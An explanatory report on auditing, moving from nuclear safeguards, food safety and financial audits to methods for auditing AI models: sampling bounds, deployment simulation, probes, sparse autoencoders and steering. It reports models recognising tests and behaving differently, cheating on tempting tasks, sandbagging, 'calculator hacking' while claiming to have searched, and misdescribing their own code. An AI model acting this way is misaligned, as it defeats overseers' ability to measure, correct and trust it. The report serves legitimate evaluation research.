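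The figures also come from the operator, who could make the example balance perfectly by recording receipts of 39 kilograms instead of 40. Inspectors therefore compare receipts with the sender's records. They count containers, weigh or scan a random selection, and send samples to laboratories the IAEA chooses.

Measuring everything again at every visit would take too long, so once an inspector has measured a container, she can put a seal on it and leave a camera recording the room. The seal should show whether anyone has opened the container, though it won't keep them out. If its identifying marks match her record and the footage has no gaps, she can keep relying on the old measurement. She has to measure again if the seal is broken.

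All of this covers only the material that the state has declared. To look for undeclared material, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory analyses the microscopic particles that the cloths pick up. In 2003, swabs from Iranian sites revealed particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared making. Iran said that the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. The swabs had correctly identified the particles but did not show how they got there, and it took years for the IAEA to find that the evidence tended to support Iran's explanation for most of them.

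### Controlling the process in a food factory

Testing the finished product is a limited way to check food. A test for bacteria destroys the sample and can take days, and contamination is often patchy, so a few clean packets aren't much reassurance about the rest of the batch. When the food company Pillsbury began making food for astronauts around 1960, it found that it would have to use up a large part of every batch on tests to get the confidence that NASA wanted.

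Pillsbury, NASA and the US Army developed a different approach, now known as hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The factory lists the possible hazards and finds the steps where it can prevent each one. It sets a measurable limit for each of those steps, monitors the step, and decides in advance what to do if the process goes outside the limit. The US government made HACCP compulsory for meat and poultry plants in a 1996 rule.

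Milk pasteurisation is another example. The milk is commonly heated to at least 72°C for at least 15 seconds. A sensor reads the temperature as the milk leaves the heated section, and a valve sends the milk back if the temperature is too low. The factory therefore checks all of the milk instead of a few cartons, and finds any underheated milk in time to heat it again.

Because the sensor measures temperature rather than bacteria, the check works only if earlier experiments have shown that this much heat kills the bacteria in question, and if the sensor is accurate. A sensor that reads two degrees high will let underheated milk through all day, and the records will show no problem. Inspectors therefore compare the sensor with a reference thermometer.

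Heating also doesn't kill bacteria that get in afterwards. *Listeria*, for instance, can live in drains and machinery and grow in the cold. Factories look for it by swabbing equipment and floors, which can reveal it before it reaches the product. In 2008, more than 20 people in Canada died in an outbreak linked to a Maple Leaf Foods meat plant in Toronto. Swabs from the plant had repeatedly tested positive for *Listeria* over the previous months. Staff cleaned up after each positive result but didn't look for a pattern, and the company later concluded that the bacteria had probably been living deep inside its slicing machines.

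Food companies still test finished products, partly because a control plan covers only the hazards that somebody thought of.

### Counting the stock

Auditors of company accounts began checking assets themselves after a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, came to light in 1938. About $19 million of the company's reported $87 million in assets did not exist. Roughly $10 million of this was stock supposedly held in Canadian warehouses, and most of the rest was money supposedly owed by customers. The company's president, who called himself Coster, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. He and his brothers had forged the paperwork for an entire trading business.

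The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had checked the paperwork. American auditors at the time did not normally attend stock counts or write to a client's customers, and either step might well have exposed the fraud. In 1939 the accountants' professional body made both steps normal practice.

The way an auditor selects items at a stock count limits what she can learn from it. The PCAOB treats the direction of a test as part of its relevance. She can find listed stock that doesn't exist by picking entries from the stock list and looking for the goods, but she has to start from the shelf to find goods that are missing from the list. If she checks only the most valuable items, she can't project the result onto the rest.

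Direct inspection can also mislead when the sample doesn't represent the whole. In 1963 it turned out that a New Jersey company had borrowed heavily against tanks of salad oil that held mostly water, with some oil floating on top. Inspectors had dipped the tanks and found oil. They had made the same mistake as a stack tester who samples unmixed gas at one point.

### Asking the bank

An auditor can't count the money in a bank account, so the bank's own records are the nearest thing to the source. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The money was supposedly in accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents in their names were forgeries.

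Wirecard had earlier claimed to hold a large part of its cash at a bank in Singapore. According to press reports after the collapse, its auditor, EY, had for several years relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly. Wirecard or the trustee could have altered this evidence before EY received it.

The current US rules on asking third parties are in PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. They did not govern Wirecard's audits, but they address the same weakness. The auditor herself must choose what to confirm, send the request directly to the bank or customer, and receive the reply directly. A reply by telephone doesn't count. If the reply goes to the company first, she must ask the sender to send it again, directly to her.

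For cash held by third parties, she must get this kind of confirmation or look directly at information the outside source maintains, for instance on the bank's secure website. A Federal Register (2023) notice lists this as a new requirement. For money owed by customers, but not for cash, the PCAOB lets her use indirect evidence, such as shipping documents, if experience suggests that direct evidence isn't feasible.

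Several of the other rules are about how a confirmation can fail:

- **The wording of the request.** "Do you agree that the balance is €10 million?" invites a careless yes. Leaving the amount blank may produce better evidence, but fewer people reply because it's more work.
- **Silence.** Some requests ask for a reply only if the figure is wrong. A missing reply could mean that the figure is right or that nobody opened the letter, so these requests are never enough by themselves.
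- **Interception.** A reply from a different address, or one without a signature or any trace of the original request, may have come from somebody else.
- **Intermediaries.** Many confirmations now go through an electronic service. The auditor has to check the service's controls, and she can't use it if the company is able to override them.

Direct confirmation still depends on the person who replies being honest and knowledgeable. One of the Philippine banks suspended a junior manager whose signature appeared on a forged Wirecard document. An auditor who had written to that manager might have received a false answer straight from the bank.

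### Who controls the test?

In all of these fields, auditors try to choose the time of the test, check the instrument, keep hold of the sample and compare the result with the records, but they rarely manage all four.

The timing of a test is often the hardest part to control. Power plants have to tell EPA and state agencies when they will hold certification tests of their monitors, so the plant knows the date before the regulator does. EPA's *National Stack Testing Guidance* (2007), a set of slides, lists advance notice, unrepresentative conditions, stoppages and postponements among the issues the agency's guidance had to address. If a plant can stop a test when the readings look bad, it can choose which readings to file. The IAEA makes some of its visits at short notice or unannounced for this reason.

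Instruments are easier to check. The Alabama Department of Environmental Management's *Particulate Sampling Guidelines and Reporting Format* (2022) requires testers to bring calibration data for their meters and pitot tubes to the site, and the department may void a test if the records for a gas analyser are missing. For a bank confirmation, the equivalent is checking that the address belongs to the bank.

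Samples can leak on the way from the stack to the laboratory, so a Method 5 tester seals the containers and marks the liquid level of the acetone rinse before shipping. If the level has dropped noticeably on arrival, the analyst must void the sample or correct the result by an approved method.

The last step is to compare the reading with the records. When a bank's figure differs from the company's, the auditor has to work out whether the accounts are wrong, the company's controls have failed, or both. A stack tester needs the plant's fuel and production records to check whether the plant was running normally during the test. If the furnace was at half its normal load, the 3.6 kilograms an hour may be accurate, but it isn't what the plant emits on an ordinary day.

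## What can tests of an AI model's outputs fail to show?

An auditor with only black-box access to an AI model is in much the same position as an inspector testing packets from a food factory. She collects some outputs, checks them for faults and has to infer the rest. If a fault occurs in a fraction $p$ of outputs, the chance that $n$ independent tests reveal it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose 1% of the packets contain harmful bacteria. A sample of 60 packets will include a bad one only 45% of the time, so the inspector will pass the batch more often than not.

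### What a clean result rules out

If every test comes back clean, the auditor can turn the formula around to get an upper bound on the fault rate. At 95% confidence, the bound is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A model that passes all 30 of its tests could still fail almost one time in ten, because the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 9.5%. An auditor needs 2,995 tests for a 95% chance of finding a one-in-a-thousand fault, and about three million for a one-in-a-million fault.

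Even tests that cover many conversations can miss rare failures. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested OpenAI models on about 100,000 conversations each, enough for a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million. If people then have a billion conversations with the model, the failure will happen about a hundred times.

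The formula also holds only if the person or program checking the outputs recognises every failure. If the checker misses half of them, the chance that 2,995 tests reveal a one-in-a-thousand fault falls from 95% to 78%. The tests must also be independent. An auditor who runs 30 prompts a hundred times each has 3,000 outputs, but if the fault depends on the prompt's content, she has closer to 30 independent tests.

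### When the tests don't resemble real use

The bound applies only to the kind of input the auditor tested. Suppose 5% of a model's sessions involve editing a spreadsheet, and the model corrupts data in 10% of those. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%. An auditor who asks it 2,995 ordinary questions, none of which involve editing a spreadsheet, will find no failures and calculate an upper bound of 0.1%. Asking more questions of the same kind will lower the bound but won't reveal the fault.

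Many safety tests differ from ordinary use because testers deliberately choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. OpenAI considers these tests better for severe but uncommon risks, and simulations of real use better for the range of problems that users will probably encounter.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI simulates deployment. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model the same way and compare the rates of misbehaviour.

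Across 60 comparisons for three GPT-5-series models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay at the previous model's level, largely because many rates did.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

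Outside auditors don't usually have a company's recent conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were within a factor of about three on average for three recent models. But WildChat contains little agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, and the errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to such work were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

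### Predicting rare failures from small tests

Several groups have tried to estimate rare failures without running millions of tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model's replies vary. A prompt that gets a refusal in every test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They estimate this chance for each prompt, mostly from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, and then work out how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases:

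$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

Only one prompt in $n$ has a chance of a harmful answer above $Q(n)$. The researchers fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest chances in the test.

Suppose $Q(100)$ is $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. For 10,000 prompts the chance would be about 1 in 460, and for 100,000 about 1 in 60. A model that looked safe in the small test would probably give the harmful answer to someone who found that prompt and kept trying it.

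When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their settings, including tests of only 100 prompts, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. They tested Claude models that are now old and assumed that test prompts came from the same distribution as prompts in real use.

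Newer methods make rare events happen more often, then correct the estimate for the increase. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from an unsafe version of the model in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, and the real model is 500 times less likely to give it, the real model's estimated rate is 1 in 10,000. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of about this size for a given prompt. Ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of producing even one such answer in 500 attempts.

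Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event from a model's outputs alone by splitting the event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a very long reply, one in ten of those prompts produces an extremely long one, and one in ten of those produces one that hardly stops, then a reply that hardly stops has a probability of 1 in 1,000. They got an estimate from as few as 200 tests. But their program generates the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

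These methods reduce the number of tests an auditor needs, but they don't help her choose which prompts to start from. They're also still immature. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of training a model to generate realistic examples of a rare behaviour, and none of the earlier training methods beat the simple baseline of finding some real examples by ordinary sampling and fine-tuning on them. The main difficulty with very rare behaviours is finding those first examples.

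### When the model recognises the test

Like Volkswagen's cars, AI models can often detect tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations but detects 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. It will misbehave in only 0.1% of tests, so 300 tests will have a 26% chance of revealing the problem, compared with 95% if the model detected none of them.

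The simplest way to measure this awareness is to ask the model. For *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues at the research programme LASR Labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's earlier models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

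A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks. Researchers therefore also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen searched the reasoning of six OpenAI models. The study covered a test of whether the models respect warnings and similar real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

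Anthropic also looks at the activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the procedure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for interpreting activations reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of awareness connect to a concrete choice by the model.

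| Model | What counted as awareness | In tests | In real use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | A second copy, when asked, called the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% | Williams and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | A remark in its reasoning, in tests of alignment (whether it behaves as intended) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% | Williams and colleagues |
| Six OpenAI models | A remark in their reasoning, in the warnings test | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% | Infobae |
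| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs connected to a choice | 43% | – | cheema |

The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things and partly because the tests differ. GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious clues that it was being tested, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as "solution.py". In OpenAI's simulated conversations, all the awareness rates were within 2.6 times those in real use, so more realistic tests help. But Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that a test that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. On Anthropic's measure, Mythos 5.2's rate is 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

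### Does awareness change behaviour?

Earlier evidence suggested that many models hardly change their behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues compared 25 models in 2025 and found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues found that a model's stated awareness of being tested has a limited effect.

Some models behave very differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it into cheating, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls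 it very tentative.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Attempts succeeded 61% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in its input, presumably because it took the warnings for an attack. The researchers matched the tests to real sessions only approximately, so some of the gap between the test and real use may have other causes.

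An auditor can't correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested by lowering every score a little. She would need to know whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse in each test.

### Sandbagging

A model that recognises a test of its abilities might deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging. Developers often add safeguards only after tests show that a model is good at something dangerous, such as hacking, so a model that hides the ability could be released without those safeguards.

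Outputs alone are poor evidence against sandbagging. A correct answer shows that the model can solve the problem, but a wrong one could mean that it can't or that it held back. Repeating the test doesn't help if the model holds back every time. An auditor might become suspicious of a model that fails easy questions and solves hard ones, but an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge could produce the same pattern.

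Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) says researchers have seen strategic underperformance, or sandbagging, in models from 2024. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to test in ways that minimise the risk of sandbagging. A model could also distort measurements of evaluation awareness by pretending not to recognise a test. Li and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier researchers have checked for this.

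### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can show an auditor why a model did something. If a model gave a wrong answer, for instance, its reasoning may show whether it had worked out the right one.

A model's written reasoning is partly a self-report. The model also uses this text to work out its answer, so what it writes early on affects what it does later. But the text is still another output, and nothing forces the model to mention everything that influenced its answer.

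Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found evaluation awareness in the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 0.8%, while tools that read the model's activations found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%. Those tools can make mistakes too, so 6.5% can't be treated as the true rate. But an auditor who assumed the model was unaware whenever its reasoning didn't mention being tested would probably have missed most of the cases. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it tests models for deception and wants companies to give outside evaluators more access.

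A model's account of its own work can also be false. peralice at first thought that the programs grading Fable 5.2 were wrongly flagging it for cheating, because the model's description of its solutions seemed innocent. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had described.

Written reasoning is still useful. Williams and colleagues think models generally reveal enough of their intent for researchers to detect deception today, but warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intent. For many faults, an auditor doesn't need the reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from their grading model, the average error in their predictions for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, which makes sense because the fault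 is that the model keeps its doubts out of the answer.

### The argument that outputs aren't enough

Many of these problems appear in Casper and colleagues' 2024 argument against relying on black-box audits. Its main premises are:

1. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so she has to guess which ones matter. She can easily miss failures that need an unusual input, such as a trigger that someone planted during training.
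2. One bad output proves that a failure exists, but no finite number of good outputs can prove that it doesn't, unless the auditor makes further assumptions.
3. The results depend on which inputs she picks. A developer who knows them can also change the model's answers to those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw.
4. Outputs say little about causes. She can't test a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who only trains the model on the bad examples may leave the real problem in place.
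5. White-box access lets her do more. She can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, fine-tune the model to bring out suppressed abilities, and study how it represents information.
6. Outside-the-box access lets her trace problems to the training data, and see what the developer knew and how it responded.

Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone, and that audit reports should state what access the auditor had.

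The first two premises follow from the arithmetic. They matter most for rare and severe failures, since a few thousand realistic tests can measure common failures quite well. The third premise has become stronger since 2024, because a model that recognises tests can now behave differently on them without any action by the developer.

The fifth is more open to dispute. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. They say that if a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) can't predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, this is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of good outputs. But the classifier might fail because it isn't good enough. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it when choosing an answer. Casper and colleagues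 accept that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

### The case for testing outputs

Models cause harm through their outputs. Worrying activations hurt nobody if the model never produces a harmful output, and a model might still delete a customer's files even when its activations look reassuring.

Output tests are also easy to repeat, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they work on any model, whatever its internal design. Their results are certain to match the system's behaviour in practice only if the auditor tested the same system that customers use, on the inputs customers give it, and the model didn't behave differently because of the test. The paper therefore goes too far in saying that the match is guaranteed.

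Models are easy to compare by their outputs. Sheahan and Carroll gave the same 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Anthropic researchers had also ranked 11 of these models, using artificial scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They also aren't sure that either ranking measures serious risks, since both might mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. Even so, comparing the activations of 15 differently built models would be far harder, and few outsiders could get access to them all.

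Professional AI testers make fairly modest claims about their results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to make sure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. He also thought there was now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research non-profit, said evaluation results were still among the best evidence the industry has.

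Internal evidence can be harder to interpret than outputs. cheema's complaint about the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 is that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the other safety results. Finding out requires comparing what the model does when it believes it is in a test with what it does when it doesn't. peralice made a small comparison of this kind on Fable 5.2, which thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. The comparison took one extra line in the prompt and no access to the activations.

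## How can auditors examine the model itself?

An auditor with more than black-box access can look for faults in a model's training data, activations or weights, much as a food inspector can swab the slicing machines as well as test the packaged food. She still needs to test outputs, because auditors usually confirm a finding by changing something inside the model and checking whether its behaviour changes.

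### Searching the training data

Inspecting training data requires outside-the-box access. The simplest method is to search the data. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, for example, the auditor finds the medical examples and reads them. If there are too many to read, she can have a second model rate each one for danger and start with the worst. Both methods work only if she knows what to look for and the examples that caused the behaviour resemble it.

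Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found a way to search without naming a fault in advance. They studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published its training data and several intermediate versions. They looked at one late stage, preference training. Each of its 378,341 examples contains a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer, and training makes the model favour answers like the accepted one. The method has four steps:

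1. Give real users' prompts to the model from before and after preference training, and collect both answers.
2. Run both answers through the earlier model and average the activations over each answer. Subtracting the old answer's average from the new one's gives a vector (a list of numbers) that describes how the behaviour changed.
3. Do the same for the training examples, subtracting the rejected answer's average from the accepted answer's.
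4. Compare every behaviour change with every training example, then cluster the prompts and examples that show similar patterns.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites:

$$\cos(u, d) = \frac{u \cdot d}{\|u\|\,\|d\|}$$

If the behaviour change is (3, 4) and a training example is (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, so this example pushes the model in nearly the same direction as the change. An example at (4, −3) scores 0.

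Some clusters showed harmless changes, such as putting headings in bold and giving longer replies to greetings. In another cluster, the model had begun to comply with harmful requests that came with detailed instructions. Xiao and Aranguri found that it often refused a harmful request on its own but complied if the request ended with something like "no more than 50 words". The matching training examples were mislabelled, with the compliant answer marked as accepted and the refusal as rejected. This happened by accident, because the developer had used GPT-4o to grade answers from 20 models and it sometimes gave a harmful answer the highest score.

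To test whether these examples caused the fault, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour changes for 150 prompts that triggered it, ranked all the training examples against that average, and retrained the model. Removing the top 30,000 examples, about 8% of the data, lowered the rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 random examples lowered it only to 6.7%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top 30,000 lowered it further, to 1.7%. But swapping them in 30,000 random examples also lowered the rate, to 5.0%, so part of that improvement did not depend on finding the right examples.

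For a short list of 3,000 examples, removing those that a language model rated worst worked better than removing those ranked worst by activations, reducing harmful answers to 3.5% rather than 5.1%. However, rating all the examples cost about $500, while ranking them by activations cost about $30, before any retraining. A third approach, calculating how each example would change the weights, cost about $320 here. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that existing methods of tracing behaviour to data struggle with modern models because those models have so many weights.

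Few auditors could repeat the whole procedure. A high similarity score is only a lead until retraining confirms it, and retraining requires the data, an earlier version of the model and a lot of computing power. Xiao and Aranguri say that OLMo is the only recent, competitive open model family whose data and earlier versions are public.

Data can also teach a model a behaviour that the data doesn't resemble. One of the models examined in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, so an auditor who searched those lists for cats would have found nothing.

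### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is a lie. Grey-box access is enough to use a probe if the developer supplies activations from the right layer.

The auditor collects statements that she can label as lies or honest, runs them through the model, and records the activations $h$ at one layer. She then looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

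$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

close to 1 for the lies and close to 0 for the honest statements. In practice, a computer minimises

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a lie and 0 otherwise. There is usually an extra penalty on large weights, which makes the probe less likely to depend on accidents in a few examples. Finally, she tests the probe on statements that she kept out of the fitting.

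Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how a probe works. Suppose that honest statements have activations of (0, 0) and lies have activations of (1, 3). A fit might give $w = (0.4, 1.2)$ and $b = -2$. For a lie, the sum is $0.4 \times 1 + 1.2 \times 3 - 2 = 2$, so $p$ is 0.88. For an honest statement, the sum is −2 and $p$ is 0.12. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies every statement correctly.

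Now suppose that only the first number has to do with lying. The second is high when the text is fiction, and all the lies in the auditor's collection came from characters in stories. Here is what the same probe does with other statements:

| Statement | Activations | $w \cdot h + b$ | $p$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie in a story | (1, 3) | 2 | 0.88 | Lie |
| Honest remark outside a story | (0, 0) | −2 | 0.12 | Honest |
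| Lie outside a story | (1, 0) | −1.6 | 0.17 | Honest |
| Honest remark in a story | (0, 3) | 1.6 | 0.83 | Lie |

The probe mostly detects fiction. Testing it on more statements from the same collection wouldn't reveal this, because fiction and lying are correlated there. The auditor has to add lies from outside fiction and honest remarks from inside it, which she will only know to do if she suspects that the probe might be detecting fiction instead of lying. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can pick up many other correlates of lying.

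Auditors can partly check what a direction represents by comparing it with outside facts. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) found a direction for gender in the activations of four models and measured how far first names lay along it. These measurements had a correlation of between 0.70 and 0.82 with the share of girls among babies given each name in US birth records. The direction is clearly related to gender, but on those figures the share of girls accounts for only about half to two-thirds of the variation in the measurements.

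To find out whether the model uses the property at all, the auditor has to alter the activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe covers only the property that the auditor thought of. A sparse autoencoder gives her a long list of candidate properties without any labelled examples. It is a small separate network that somebody trains on a large number of activations from one layer. It turns each activation vector $h$ into a longer list of features $a$, then uses those features to reconstruct $h$:

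$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d\, a + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss such as

$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first part of the loss is large when the reconstruction is poor. The second part is a penalty that is large when many features are active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each feature's direction is a column of $W_d$. The trainer usually fixes the column's length at 1 so that the network can't reduce the penalty by shrinking the features and lengthening the directions.

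Suppose $h$ is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could reconstruct $h$ perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two features, or with a strength of 5 on the third. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that a direction that can reconstruct many activations on its own stands for something a person would recognise.

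Someone then has to work out what each feature means. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed a language model ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't, then asked it for a label, so each label is a guess based on twenty phrases. They used a ready-made autoencoder with 65,536 features but found labels for only 61,521. They suggest that the rest may be missing because the autoencoder's maker, Goodfire, had removed many harmful features, which a safety auditor might want most.

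Jiang and colleagues used the autoencoder to analyze text rather than the model it was trained on. They ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each document. This requires no access to the model under audit, so an auditor who has only the training data could do it.

Auditors can use a model's features to search texts. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary search by meaning returned a text about corrupted memory, while a search by features returned one that actually repeated itself ("de la peur et de la peur et").

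Another is looking for features that occur together suspiciously often. If features $i$ and $j$ appear in fractions $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the documents, and both appear in a fraction $p_{ij}$, the measure is

$$\frac{\log\left(p_{ij} / (p_i\, p_j)\right)}{-\log p_{ij}}$$

The measure is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always appear together. If 500 out of 10,000 documents contain one feature, 200 contain the other and 150 contain both, the measure is 0.64. Only about 10 documents would contain both by chance. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs whose labels had little in common.

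They tried this on 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tülu 3, another open model. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts appeared alongside a feature for "hope" in the answers. These answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct." A language model that read the same data did not find the pattern.

Jiang and colleagues then tested Tülu on new prompts and confirmed that it had learned the phrase. Tülu tended to use the phrase for problems with several parts and a named character, sometimes even when the problem was about programming. A different fine-tuned version of the same base model never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training answers. The habit is harmless, but the researchers found it without knowing what to search for.

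An inactive feature is weaker evidence than an active one. In a problem called feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases, so a feature for animals might stay inactive when the text is about dogs. An autoencoder also can't show anything that it fails to reconstruct, and it learns only features that were useful for the text it was trained on. If an auditor finds no active feature for deception, the autoencoder may lack a good one.

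### Steering

Steering is a way to test whether a direction in the activations affects what the model does. While the model is running, the auditor adds a multiple of a vector $v$ to the activations at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The model then finishes its calculation from $h'$, and the auditor compares the output with the normal one. She needs white-box access, or an intermediary who will make the changes for her.

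A common choice for $v$ is the average activation for examples with some property minus the average for examples without it. Xiao and Aranguri tested their direction for the formatting fault by adding it, at twice its normal strength, to the version of OLMo 2 from before preference training, which did not have the fault. The share of harmful answers to requests with formatting instructions rose from 0% to 29%, while requests without such instructions were hardly affected. The direction was therefore at least fairly specific to the fault and not just a general push towards harm.

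Cyberey and colleagues turn steering into an audit measure with a pass mark. Their example is a bank that uses a model to predict whether loan applicants are a bad risk:

1. Establish how the bank uses the model, what goes in and what comes out.
2. State the requirement. Here, an applicant's gender should not affect the prediction.
3. Write test prompts, in this case applicants' financial profiles, and remove any mention of gender.
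4. Find a direction for gender in the activations, using a separate set of texts.
5. Move each applicant's activations along that direction and record the predictions.
6. Calculate how much the predictions changed, and compare the result with a threshold.

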